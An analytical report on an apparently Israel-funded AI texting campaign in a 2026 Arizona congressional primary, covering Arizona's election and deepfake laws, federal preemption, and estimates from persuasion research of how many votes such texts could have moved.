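The Arizona Revised Statutes' *16-1021. Enforcement by attorney general and county, city or town attorney* lets the attorney general enforce the state's election laws, which are in Title 16, only in elections for state offices, the legislature, higher state judges and statewide ballot measures. Local prosecutors enforce them in county, city and town elections. The section doesn't list US House races for either, although Arizona's counties run the voting for them.

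The *Election Complaint* page of the Arizona Attorney General's Office limits investigations to statewide elections, and Newkirk was running in one of nine congressional districts. It also requires first-hand knowledge and rules out allegations based on news articles. Newkirk had first-hand knowledge of the texts on his own phone, but he relied on reporters for the connection to Israel. The office may refer complaints to federal agencies, so Mayes could have passed this one to the Justice Department even without jurisdiction. Complaints are public records, so a reporter or voter could request a copy.

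In 2022, Republican legislators tried to extend the attorney general's powers to elections for Congress and for presidential electors. Their bill, described in *Strike everything amendment to S.B. 1475, relating to election complaints; attorney general* (Hans, 2022), would also have let the attorney general demand documents, question people under oath and subpoena people outside Arizona. Those powers would have suited this complaint, since Clock Tower X is in Ohio and SparkFire holds the sending records.

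The state Senate voted the bill down. A companion bill, the Arizona House of Representatives' *Attorney general; election complaints* (2022), never got past its second reading. Failed bills are usually poor evidence of what an existing law means, because legislators can vote no for many reasons, but these would have added congressional elections to a list that plainly lacks them.

#### How far federal law displaces state law

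Paul Boyer, a Republican state senator, objected that the 2022 bill violated the US Constitution's supremacy clause, which makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law. He also thought the bill's subpoena powers were far too broad, according to Fronteras Desk's *AZ Senate votes against bill expanding attorney general election investigation powers*. His constitutional objection is too sweeping, because the Constitution has states run congressional elections unless Congress overrides them, and states can prosecute people who cast fraudulent votes in those elections.

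He had a better point about money, because the federal campaign finance law expressly replaces state law "with respect to election to Federal office". The FEC reads this as covering the registration of political committees, the disclosure of their finances, and limits on contributions and spending. It leaves voting fraud, ballot theft and similar offences to the states. So even if Arizona had passed its own ban on foreign spending for Mayes to enforce, she probably could not have used it in Newkirk's race.

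State disclosure rules can run into the same problem. New Hampshire tried to enforce a law requiring callers to identify who was behind "push polls", campaign messages disguised as surveys. In 2014, the state's Supreme Court ruled that federal law displaced the requirement for a congressional candidate's committee. Push polls are probably the older practice most similar to texting people to ask for their views on Israel and then arguing with them.

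Federal campaign finance law hardly regulates messages that only discuss issues, so it is less likely to override a state rule about them. But Arizona's election laws would also have little to do with the texts if they were only about Israel. Federal law would control much of what the state could do about the texts if they were about the election.

### Arizona's laws on AI and the Chaplik suit

Arizona passed two laws on AI and candidates in 2024, largely because legislators feared convincing fakes. The sponsor of one testified that he could use AI to make a lifelike version of a committee chairman and have it do something "uncharacteristic or untrue" (KAWC, 2024).

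The first of the two laws is *16-1024. Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions*, in the Arizona Revised Statutes. It requires anyone who creates and distributes a deceptive deepfake of a candidate in the 90 days before an election to state clearly that it contains AI-generated content. The law applies only if the creator knows the depiction is false and intends both to damage the candidate's reputation and to make people believe that someone really said or did the thing shown. Newkirk's texts arrived within the 90-day period, which began on 22 April, but the law covers only images, audio and video, and the texts contained no deepfake of a candidate.

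The penalties are small. *Don't California My Arizona*, by Wilson and Woynerowski, puts them at $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that. A group that showed an illegal deepfake for all 90 days would owe $2,025.

The other law, the Arizona Revised Statutes' *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions*, lets people sue when AI convincingly imitates their likeness or voice without their consent. A candidate with an election in the next 180 days can ask for a preliminary ruling that the material is fake, and the judge must decide within two working days. "John" did not imitate any particular person. Even a text falsely signed "Noah Newkirk" would probably fall outside the law, because a typed name is neither a likeness nor a voice.

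Joseph Chaplik, a Republican running for Congress in Arizona's 1st District, had a complaint that came much closer. On 9 July 2026 he sued Conservatives for Effective Government, a Virginia-based super PAC, over signs that called him a "job killer". The signs showed an AI-generated image of Chaplik wearing a "Worker Power" T-shirt with a black fist on it, in front of an empty office building. They didn't disclose the use of AI, according to Phoenix New Times' *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC's attack ads*.

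The image shows a real candidate and was displayed without his consent in the weeks before his primary, so it meets several requirements that the Israel texts do not. Chaplik would still have to show that the image convincingly passed for real. The super PAC could answer that anyone would recognise the image as a cartoonish attack, or that it was satire, which both laws exempt. Neither the newspaper nor Gregg Leslie, who runs the First Amendment clinic at Arizona State University, could find an earlier case that cited either law. As of mid-July the court had not scheduled a hearing.

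The impersonation law lets candidates sue on their own, so Chaplik could go to court whether or not Mayes had power over congressional races. He asked for damages and an order stopping the advertisements, but for an image like this one, the law allows only a declaration that it is fake. Damages and injunctions under that law require, among other things, sexual content and a victim who is not a public figure. Chaplik could get them only through his other claims, such as defamation over a video about his voting record. The super PAC could also argue that federal law overrides the Arizona rules in a congressional race.

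### The Consumer Fraud Act

Mayes had much stronger powers in consumer cases, including the power to demand documents, so Newkirk would have benefited if the texts had counted as consumer fraud. The Arizona Revised Statutes' *44-1522. Unlawful practices; intended interpretation of provisions* forbids deception and the concealment of important facts, even if nobody is misled. Texts from "Friends for Peace" that left out their sponsor could easily meet that part of the test.

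However, the deception must be connected with selling or advertising "merchandise". *44-1521. Definitions* in the Arizona Revised Statutes defines merchandise broadly, to include services and intangible things, but an advertisement must try to get someone to take on an obligation or acquire an interest in merchandise. Friends for Peace asked for people's opinions, tried to change those opinions, and charged nothing. One could argue that recipients gave their personal information in place of money, but they acquired no merchandise in return.

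*Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, concerns claims about the safety of ChatGPT, a product that people use and can pay for. A suit over the texts would have involved no comparable product. Mayes could have tried to apply consumer fraud law more broadly, but a court would have had good reason to worry about letting a state official use it to police political arguments.

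### Should the law go further?

Congress could extend the foreign-money ban. According to Congress Docket's summary of a Senate bill, one provision would bar foreign nationals from paying for online messages that refer to a clearly identified federal candidate within 30 days of a primary. This would cover some messages that are not express advocacy, but not a text that contains a question about Israel and doesn't name anyone.

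A ban broad enough to cover such texts would restrict a lot of other speech, because almost any important policy is an election issue somewhere. A ban on foreigners paying for messages about Israel while Congress was debating aid and candidates were arguing over it would stop Clock Tower X's texts, but it could also stop a London charity from advertising about hunger in Gaza. Americans also have a right to hear foreign arguments. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

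Free-speech advocates sometimes cite *Bluman* itself as a warning. Kavanaugh applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, but he assumed only for the sake of argument that it was required, because he thought the ban would survive it anyway. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Rereading Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* therefore reads too much into the opinion when it takes the use of that test as a sign of how seriously the court regarded the threat to speech. Kavanaugh's decision to exempt issue messages better supports the advocates' position.

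A ban limited to foreign governments would be easier to defend than one covering every foreign citizen. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and Israel's government would have trouble claiming greater rights. But Clock Tower X is an American company, and the people it texts have their own right to receive its messages. Courts have not settled how far such bans can go. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit lifted an order blocking an Ohio law against foreign spending, but left a lower court to consider the part about ballot issues. The ballot-issue question is the closest to this one because a ballot issue, like aid to Israel, is a policy dispute that involves no candidate.

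Broad laws against AI fakes have also faced legal challenges. More than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). A federal court struck down two of California's in 2025, one of which banned "materially deceptive" election content and let almost anyone who received it sue. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) describes a former Montana legislator's challenge to a ban there. His group had sent out AI-made pictures of candidates holding pride flags, meant to symbolise bills they had supported. Wilson and Woynerowski argue that Arizona's laws should survive because they mostly require labels and court declarations, and exempt satire. They are probably right that such laws are less likely to be struck down than California's, though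 no court had tested Arizona's when Chaplik sued.

Disclosure is the best answer to the free-speech objection because it leaves the message alone. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld FARA's labelling rules against a challenge from a California politician who wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain. The law then called such films "political propaganda", and he feared the phrase would damage his reputation. The court reasoned that the rules didn't stop anyone from showing the films and gave the public more information. A notice in the Friends for Peace texts would probably have meant fewer replies for Clock Tower X, but its purpose is to let people decide whether to respond once they know who paid for the message.

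FARA already requires that notice, so disclosing Israel's role in the texts would require enforcement but no new law. The conspicuous statement discloses who is paying, but not whether a person or a program is answering, and Arizona's deepfake law requires an AI label only on fake images, audio and video of candidates. Arizona could require senders to disclose when software is writing their side of a political conversation. A rule covering automated persuasion generally would be better than another election law because it would avoid much of the trouble over congressional races.

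## The July 2026 result, and whether the texts could have affected it

Greg Stanton won the Democratic primary on 21 July 2026 with 35,551 votes (62.3%) to Newkirk's 21,544 (37.7%), a margin of 14,007. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so for the Friends for Peace texts to have decided the race, they must have moved at least 7,004 people from Newkirk to Stanton.

The texts almost certainly came nowhere near that. Experiments have found that a conversation with AI can change people's political views, sometimes by a surprising amount. But people have to take part in the conversation, and few do when a stranger texts them. The texts won Stanton less than one vote in this district on plausible assumptions, and about 250 on very generous ones.

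### Two polls and a count

Polls conducted for the two sides differed widely on the size of Stanton's lead. Stanton released one that put him ahead by 33 points, 56% to 23%, with 21% undecided. FM3 Research had interviewed 422 registered voters for it from 27 to 29 June. Dayen thought it odd for an incumbent to publicise such a lead, and guessed that Stanton wanted to calm his supporters or discourage people from funding Newkirk. A week later, Braun Research surveyed 424 likely voters for A Fight Worth Having, a group that backed Newkirk, and found Stanton ahead by 8 points, 46% to 38%.

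Stanton won by 24.5 points, about halfway between his leads in the two polls. Among people who named a candidate, he led by 42 points in his own poll and by a little under 10 in the other. Both polls missed by more than chance usually explains in samples of that size.

Stanton's poll fits the result better. If its figures were right in late June, about 70% of undecided voters later chose Newkirk, which is believable for a challenger many people had barely heard of. For the other poll to have been right in early July, nearly every undecided voter must have chosen Stanton. More likely, it overstated Newkirk's support.

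The texts are unlikely to explain why Stanton won by much more than the July poll suggested, even if the poll was accurate and something hurt Newkirk in the last two weeks. They had already been arriving for at least a month when Braun Research did its interviews. Two other things were new. An affiliate of Leading the Future, the AI industry's political group, began spending for Stanton in early July. The Young Democrats of Arizona also withdrew their endorsement of Newkirk, citing "concerning patterns of behavior". According to Dayen, they apparently relied on a ten-year-old article that its author had since retracted.

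The July poll was right on one point, that later ballots would be better for Newkirk. It had him ahead by 41% to 30% among people who had not yet voted, about half the electorate. The first results on election night gave Stanton 68.1%, The Jerusalem Post reported, and his share then fell by almost 6 points. If those first results covered three-quarters of the ballots, Newkirk won the remaining quarter by about 55% to 45%.

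This is weak evidence against a large effect from the texts. People who voted in late July had more time to receive them than those who voted in late June, so if the texts were winning many votes for Stanton, one might expect him to do better among late voters. But late voters differ from early ones in other ways, including age, so the comparison can't rule out a modest effect.

Newkirk's complaint did not concern the vote count, which went smoothly. Maricopa County's supervisors approved the results on 3 August. Axios (2026) reported that the county had posted 99.6% of results within 24 hours, faster than ever before. Maricopa County's *Supervisor's Message* (2026) put turnout at more than 677,000 ballots, nearly 27% of the county's registered voters. In November, Stanton beat the Republican Zuhdi Jasser with 62.4% of the vote.

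### The money

By the end of June, Stanton's campaign had spent $1.1 million, about 18 times Newkirk's $60,000, and still had $2 million in the bank. Less than 5% of what he raised came from people who gave under $200. Over $600,000 came from the political committees of companies and trade groups, including health insurers, airlines and weapons manufacturers.

The Leading the Future affiliate spent $227,000 on advertisements and text messages for Stanton, one and a half times what Newkirk had raised by then. Dayen wondered why the AI industry would defend someone who seemed so far ahead, and suggested that Stanton's lead might be less secure than it looked. Newkirk had also organised opposition to an AI data centre in Ahwatukee, a part of Phoenix in the district, though nobody has shown that this prompted the spending.

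SparkFire had received about $6.5 million for the Israel texts by mid-May, an average of about $15,000 for each of the country's 435 congressional districts. The Leading the Future affiliate spent around 15 times that amount in this district, openly supporting Stanton. If outside spending won him votes, it is much more likely to have been the AI industry's than Israel's.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted Newkirk's defeat with the success of challengers from the left against more centrist Democrats elsewhere in the country. Several of the winners were sharply critical of Israel. The texts went to people all over the United States, but they did not stop such candidates from winning. These wins are weak evidence about the texts' effect in any one district, because nobody knows how the candidates would have done without the texts.

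### How much a conversation with AI can change a person's views

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* by Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), published in *Science*, is the largest study of the subject. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, the researchers tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was trying to change their view, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people no model had tried to persuade.

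The average version they tested moved people by a little over 9 points. The most persuasive one moved them by about 16 points, and by 26 among those who initially disagreed with its position. These are big effects for conversations that typically lasted about nine minutes. Talking with a model was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a short message it had written.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Versions that made more factual claims changed more minds, but they also got more of them wrong. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it well, mattered more than using a larger one. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on what SparkFire's software could write. The circular exchange that Beth Surdut described is close to the opposite of what worked best in the experiments. John gave Jessica some claims about Gaza and a video, so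 their exchange was closer to what worked.

A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found a more durable change. Conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Those participants had described the theory and their reasons for believing it in their own words, so the model could respond directly to what they wrote.

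The British study measured views on issues, while *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measured support for candidates. The researchers recruited about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, about 1,500 Canadians before their 2025 federal election and about 2,100 Poles before their 2025 presidential election. Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random.

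In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was roughly four times as large as the effects researchers had measured for video advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. In Canada and Poland, the models moved supporters of the other side by about 10 points. As in the British study, the models persuaded people mainly by using facts, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from doing so.

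A House primary is probably closer to the Canadian and Polish cases. Nearly every American had a firm opinion of Trump by 2024, whereas many Democrats in Tempe knew little about Newkirk. Both candidates were also Democrats, so voters could not choose by party. Ten points is therefore a reasonable upper estimate for the effect of a conversation that argued for Stanton, though the known texts argued only about Israel.

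SparkFire stores people's answers and uses them in later messages, which could make its texts more persuasive, but researchers disagree about how much personal information helps. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or the model. When the model had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds of agreement were 81% higher than with a human debater who had no such facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added less than one point on average. Their result deserves more weight because their sample was far larger, although neither study tested the detailed record that a company could build over days of texting.

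### Why strangers' texts should work less well

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them to finish, so almost all of them had the conversation. A person who gets an unexpected text has no such reason to continue and can just delete it.

Chen, Kalla, Le and colleagues (2025) built their study around this difference. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* separates persuasion into two steps, which the political scientist John Zaller had called receiving a message and accepting it. A survey experiment guarantees that participants receive the message and measures whether they accept it, but a campaign has to achieve both steps.

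Suppose a conversation moves people by 4 points, but only 2% of the people texted have one. The average change across everyone texted is then 0.08 points. If each point means that 1 person in 100 changes sides, the sender has to text 10,000 people to gain eight. A much better chatbot could perhaps double the 4 points, but it would have no effect on the 98% who never answered.

In two experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. Using simulations that included the cost of getting people's attention, they estimated that persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with the usual campaign methods. They also concluded that the usual methods were much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more advertising but can't easily find more people who want to talk with a chatbot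 about politics.

The people who answered Friends for Peace also had reasons to be warier than paid study participants. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking with AI as part of a study, while SparkFire's recipients did not know who was texting them, and some thought it was a scam. The use of AI alone might not have bothered them much. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) told some of their 1,601 American participants that AI had written a policy message, and it persuaded them about as well as it did the others. But SparkFire's recipients had more reason to distrust an argument about Israel from someone who wouldn't say who was paying.

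Experiments also usually measure opinions minutes after the conversation, but someone who texted with John in early June might not have voted until late July. In between, that person could have heard Newkirk talk about Gaza, seen Stanton's advertisements and read about the vote in Congress on aid to Israel.

The texts might have been more effective than the experiments suggest. Jessica's exchange lasted three days, much longer than nine minutes. SparkFire could also have used better models than those in the published studies, which date from 2025 or earlier, since AI had improved a great deal by the summer of 2026. And some short conversations between strangers do have lasting effects. *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) found that canvassers who talked with Miami voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months. John's offer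 of a "listening ear" sounds a little like the canvassers' method of asking people about their own experiences without judging them. But the canvassers talked to voters face to face, and John soon began disputing the news from Gaza.

Field trials of political texting have mostly measured whether people vote, because researchers can check that in public records. In *Don't Forget to Vote*, Dale and Strauss (2009) sent reminders to people who had recently registered and given their mobile numbers, and turnout rose by about 3 percentage points. In *Text Messages as Mobilization Tools*, Malhotra, Michelson, Rogers and colleagues (2011) tested unsolicited reminders from election officials in San Mateo County, California, and turnout rose by less than 1 point. The trials covered different elections, so the gap between their results may not be due to consent alone. Both messages asked people to do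 something most of them already approved of, which is easier than changing their minds.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) examined 49 field experiments on persuasion by mail, telephone, canvassing and advertising. Its best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. The paper found more signs of persuasion in primaries, where party labels don't settle the choice for most voters, so it would be wrong to apply the general-election estimate to Newkirk's race. The texts could have had some effect on the people who answered them.

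### An estimate for Arizona's 4th District

The number of votes the texts could have moved is the product of four numbers: how many phones SparkFire texted in the district, the share of those phones that belonged to people who voted in the Democratic primary, the share of those voters who had a conversation, and the share of those conversations that moved a vote from Newkirk to Stanton. SparkFire knows the first number and could work out the third, but anyone without its records has to assume all four.

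| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones texted in the district | 1,700 | 7,000 | 50,000 |
| Share belonging to Democratic primary voters | 10% | 14% | 50% |
| Share of those voters who had a conversation | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Net share of conversations that moved a vote to Stanton | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| **Votes moved to Stanton** | **0.01** | **0.4** | **250** |

The middle figure for phones assumes that SparkFire texted three million phones, spread evenly over the country. The low figure is a quarter of the middle one. The high figure is seven times the middle one, so it requires either a national campaign of more than 20 million phones or a deliberate effort to send extra texts to this district, for which there is no public evidence.

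*Primary voters.* The Arizona Secretary of State's *State of Arizona Registration Report* (2026) lists 416,152 active voters in the district at the primary. They include 124,122 Democrats and 149,934 people outside the recognised parties, most of them independents. Those two groups could vote in the Democratic primary, but only about a fifth of them did. Independents had to ask for a party's ballot first, and the Pima County Recorder (2026) noted that some in that county who chose one never cast it. The 57,095 people who voted for Stanton or Newkirk were about 14% of the district's active voters. That is the middle figure, and it is for texts sent without regard to party. The low figure allows for phones belonging to unregistered people, and the high figure is for texts sent to a list of likely Democratic voters.

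The middle figure for conversations, 2%, is the response rate Mitchell gave for another vendor's texts. It may be too high, because some replies to Friends for Peace would have been a single word such as "stop" rather than real conversations. The high figure assumes five times the middle rate.

*Effect.* The middle figure, 2%, is roughly half the 3.9 points that Lin and colleagues found for Harris, because the texts did not argue for Stanton and some of the effect would have faded before people voted. It may still be too high. The high figure assumes that each conversation argued for Stanton as effectively as the models argued for candidates in Canada and Poland, that none of the effect faded, and that a shift of 10 points on a scale equals 10 votes from every 100 people. It also counts conversations with voters who already supported Stanton and had no vote to switch.

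In the middle case, SparkFire texted about 980 primary voters and had conversations with about 20 of them. The expected gain for Stanton was 0.4 votes, so the texts probably changed no votes. In the high case, SparkFire had 2,500 conversations and moved 250 votes. Without that shift, Stanton would have won 61.8% to 38.2%.

The high case is still 28 times too small to have changed the winner. Even if SparkFire's advertised 45% conversion rate meant that 45% of the people it talked with had changed their votes, the high case would produce only 1,125 changed votes.

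If the texts decided the race, Newkirk would have had at least 28,548 supporters without them, and the texts cost him about a quarter of those people. If all 28,548 had conversations with the software, and it was as persuasive as the AI models in the Canadian and Polish experiments, he would have lost about 2,850 supporters, well under half the number required. To change the result, the texts would have had to reach all of his potential voters and be more than twice as persuasive as those models, without mentioning either candidate.

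Chen and colleagues' cost figures provide a separate check. An average district's share of SparkFire's $6.5 million was about $15,000. At $48 to $74 per person, that would pay to persuade about 200 to 310 people, of whom 14%, or 28 to 43, would have been Democratic primary voters. This is higher than the middle case because Chen and colleagues assumed a cheaper way of getting people to talk than SparkFire seems to have had. Even at $48 per person, the whole $46.5 million arrangement with Clock Tower X, including advertising and websites, would have paid to persuade only about 300 primary voters in each district. Changing their minds about Israel would not necessarily have changed their votes.

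At the same prices, moving 7,004 voters would have cost between $336,000 and $518,000. Israel could have afforded that, but it would have had difficulty finding enough Democrats in the district willing to text with a stranger about Israel.

The texts could also have changed the result by keeping Newkirk's supporters at home. That would have been even harder, because a supporter who stays home changes the gap by only one vote, while one who switches to Stanton changes it by two. The texts would have had to keep about 14,000 Newkirk supporters at home, nearly two-thirds as many as voted for him. In the California trial, even texts written to affect turnout changed it by less than 1 percentage point.

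The estimate also assumes that the texts helped Stanton, but they could easily have reduced his lead by annoying more primary voters than they persuaded. In a group as small as the 20 people in the middle case, one or two strong reactions could determine whether the texts helped or hurt him.

People who never replied to the opening text received almost no argument, only a question about Israel. The question might have made them think of Gaza, but most people who follow the news had already heard about it. If one in every thousand non-repliers in the high case changed their vote as a result, that would add fewer than 25 votes, which could have gone to either candidate.

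### Smaller effects and what they matter for

The texts had a better chance of changing opinions of Israel across the country, which is what Clock Tower X was contracted to do. Suppose each of the 100,000 nationwide conversations in the earlier example was as persuasive as the average version that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. If we again treat points on the opinion scale as percentages of people persuaded, about 9,400 people would have adopted Israel's view. If 40% of the effect lasted a month, fewer than 4,000 would still have held that view.

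Israel would have paid roughly $1,700 for each lasting change of mind. Advertising would probably have been cheaper, though the texts also gathered people's opinions. In a country of more than 250 million adults, a few thousand changed minds would be far too few to show up in a national poll.

A few hundred votes can decide an election, however. Kris Mayes was first elected attorney general in 2022 by 280 votes out of about 2.5 million. Switching 250 voters from one candidate to the other, as in the high case, changes the gap between them by 500 votes. A campaign like SparkFire's could therefore change the winner of a very close race if it concentrated on the right voters and argued openly for a candidate. Stanton's race was not close, and nothing public suggests that SparkFire did either of those things there.

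The size of Stanton's win does not settle whether anyone broke the law, because neither the foreign-money ban nor FARA depends on whether a message works. A foreign government that paid for texts telling people to vote for Stanton would have broken the ban even if every recipient had deleted them. Similarly, a ten-vote defeat for Newkirk would not have made texts that only discussed Israel illegal under the ban.

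## Replies, new disclosures and official action, July to December 2026

Newkirk's defeat did not settle his complaint. Its last known status is from mid-July, about a week before the primary, when Dayen reported that Newkirk had heard nothing and that the attorney general's office had not answered a request for an update. As of early December, no reply, referral, investigation or closing letter has become public.

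Mayes's office most likely stayed silent because it considered the complaint outside its powers. Arizona law gives it no clear role in US House races. It could also have passed the complaint to a federal agency without announcing it, or set it aside after the primary. Prosecutors often decline to discuss open investigations, so the silence doesn't rule one out. But if the office was never going to act, a short letter in June saying so would have helped Newkirk by giving him several weeks before the vote to take the matter to the Justice Department.

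After 21 July it was too late to protect the primary, but an investigator could still have found out who received the texts. SparkFire's sending records are the best evidence of that. Companies routinely delete old data, so the delay may matter more than Newkirk's loss.

### How Parscale and Israel defended the campaign

On 16 July, Parscale defended his work in a statement to the Washington Examiner, quoted in *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance’s claim of Israeli influence campaign*. He dated the effort to about 2023, when Biden was president, and wrote that he had acted because he "saw a rise in Jewish hatred" and that his goal was to strengthen relationships.

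It seems to have been his idea. Ynet, summarising the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he flew to Israel in late 2024 to pitch his services, many months before Havas hired his firm. He told officials that the companies he had built and invested in were "probably the biggest thing outside Fox News" for fighting misinformation and hatred of Jews. He also denied acting on "any government agenda". That is much harder to accept for the period when Israel was paying him and judging the results by changes in sentiment.

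The texts don't fit a campaign against antisemitism very well either. One of the opening questions the *Journal* found was about how the peace talks with Iran would affect global security. Parscale could argue that improving Israel's image protects Jews because hostility to Israel spills over into hatred of them, and that may be true of some people. But a text that hides the Israeli government's role could also feed the suspicion of secret Jewish influence that antisemites rely on.

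Parscale also said that everything he did was public through the FARA process. That is a good answer to the charge that the contracts were secret, since reporters learned about most of them from his filings. But public filings do little for someone who got a text from John and had no reason to look up Justice Department records. The *Journal* found no nonprofit or limited liability company called Friends for Peace. If the name was just a label for a marketing campaign, Parscale could have told the reporters so instead of asking what they meant by a real organisation.

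The long chain of contractors can confuse people in the business too. Targeted Communications is another American firm working for Israel through Havas. In an article about the firm, Responsible Statecraft reports that the conservative news site The Daily Caller sold advertising without knowing it was dealing with the Israeli government.

Israel's Foreign Ministry did not respond to the *Journal*'s requests for an interview, but the government has been open about its general policy. Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar said the enlarged 2026 budget for public diplomacy was for efforts "to shape consciousness" and improve the country's image abroad. Netanyahu told *60 Minutes* in May that the fall in American support for Israel correlated almost perfectly with the growth of social media. That view helps explain why Israel spends so much online, but the correlation is poor evidence that social media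 caused the fall. Social media has grown for two decades, and Israel fought wars in Gaza and Iran during the same period.

Israel's allies argue that it has to respond to campaigns by Iran and the pro-Palestinian movement. Iran does run covert influence operations, and OpenAI disclosed one in the same 2024 report that exposed STOIC. Nick Cleveland-Stout, the Quincy Institute researcher who helped uncover the payments to SparkFire, told the *Journal* that Israel was on track to spend more than any other country on influence efforts known to the US government. That comparison would not include covert Iranian spending.

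The pro-Palestinian movement is different because many of its members are Americans arguing about their own government's policy. Israel may try to persuade them, but it can't describe that as defending Americans from foreign manipulation. Neither threat explains why the texts had to leave out who was paying for them.

Some of the plans that drew criticism changed before anyone carried them out. Show Faith by Works, which had promised to send advertisements to phones near churches, told the *Journal* that it had "since gone in a different direction". Its founder, Chad Schnittger, said most of the budget had gone to a mobile museum with video displays.

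### *Time*'s findings and the Iran ceasefire

*Time*'s investigation of Parscale, published a week before the Arizona primary, was mainly about conservatives and American policy on Iran. The United States and Iran reached a temporary ceasefire deal on 17 June 2026. According to ynet's summary, a senior US official then noticed several pro-Trump influencers posting nearly identical criticisms of the deal and concluded that someone was coordinating them.

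Three people familiar with Parscale's campaign told *Time* that influencers received suggested wording in private group chats and earned money based on how many people saw and reacted to their posts. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes the magazine as saying that the operation ran through a network of connected firms under Parscale. One influencer, Eyal Yakoby, confirmed that he had taken money to fight antisemitism online, but said nobody had paid him to promote views he didn't already hold. Paying by reach can still give people who already support Israel a reason to post more often.

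Parscale told *Time* that he had never funded, organised or taken part in any effort to undermine Trump, including over the ceasefire. He also told the *Journal* that he had not hired influencers for Israel, though he is an investor in Influentable, a company that pays them. His denial about hiring is hard to reconcile with what *Time*'s three sources said, unless another firm in the network did the hiring. Nearly identical posts suggest that someone supplied the wording, but they don't show who. The group chats and the payment records for the ceasefire posts would show who did.

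Vice President JD Vance, who had been leading the talks with Iran, made the accusation on Joe Rogan's podcast on 15 July. He described a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign" to derail the deal. He did not name Parscale but referred to *Time*'s article. Reuters (2026) reported that he blamed some members of the Israeli government. Jewish Insider's *Vance alleges Israeli influence campaigns ‘manipulating’ American opinion on Iran war* (2026) quotes him as saying he is bothered when such campaigns "actually affect American political judgment". This objection is close to Newkirk's complaint about Israel moulding public opinion, and it applies whether or not an election is involved.

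Parscale's contract began about five months before the war, so Israel can't have hired him to defeat this deal, though it could have redirected him later. Havas's order tripling his firm's original monthly fee is dated 2 June, two weeks before the agreement, but the new rate applied from April, so the timing doesn't prove that Israel did so.

Netanyahu denied the accusation on 29 July, telling ABC News, "That's not our policy," according to JNS's *‘Not our policy'* (2026). He added that individuals in his government might have their own opinions but that he alone set policy. His denial doesn't fully answer Vance, since officials could have worked against the deal without Netanyahu making it policy. It also didn't address the text messages.

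Netanyahu had met Vance privately the evening before. Axios' *Netanyahu confronts Vance over his criticism of Israeli government* (2026) reports that Netanyahu opposed the agreement but did not criticise it publicly because he hoped it would collapse on its own, which it did several weeks later. Vance thought Netanyahu was using associates and friendly media in both countries to undermine him. Officials on both sides called the conversation direct.

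The Friends for Peace texts might help settle this dispute. Their question about the Iran talks is neutral. But if the software then sent messages arguing against the deal, Vance would have much better evidence than a set of matching posts, because the money for the texts came from Israel. The Justice Department could have looked for such messages, but Bondi's 2025 memo had made an inquiry less likely.

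Vance described a campaign strong enough to threaten a peace deal, but an Israeli official had told *Time* that officials were unhappy with Parscale's results. They could both be right, because changing American public opinion is far harder than stirring up a few prominent conservatives whose posts the White House reads. But the deal also had plenty of critics in both countries who didn't need to be paid to oppose it, so its collapse is weak evidence of how well Parscale's campaign worked.

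### Criticism from the right and the left

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, objected to Parscale's job at Salem Media. He asked how a registered foreign agent could be running the second-largest conservative talk network. Parscale is Salem's chief strategy officer, so "running" is an exaggeration, but Bannon was right about the conflict of interest.

Salem had not answered earlier questions about this from several outlets, but it responded to the *Journal*. Salem and Parscale said they did not pay hosts to say anything specific about Israel. They said the money had bought online advertising, which matches Clock Tower X's filing. Salem's chief executive, David Santrella, said its hosts had built their careers by saying what they think. Responsible Statecraft reported that WaterStone, a Colorado nonprofit, announced in May that it would buy the rest of Salem and take it private.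 This may make Salem's account harder to check, because private companies usually publish much less about their finances.

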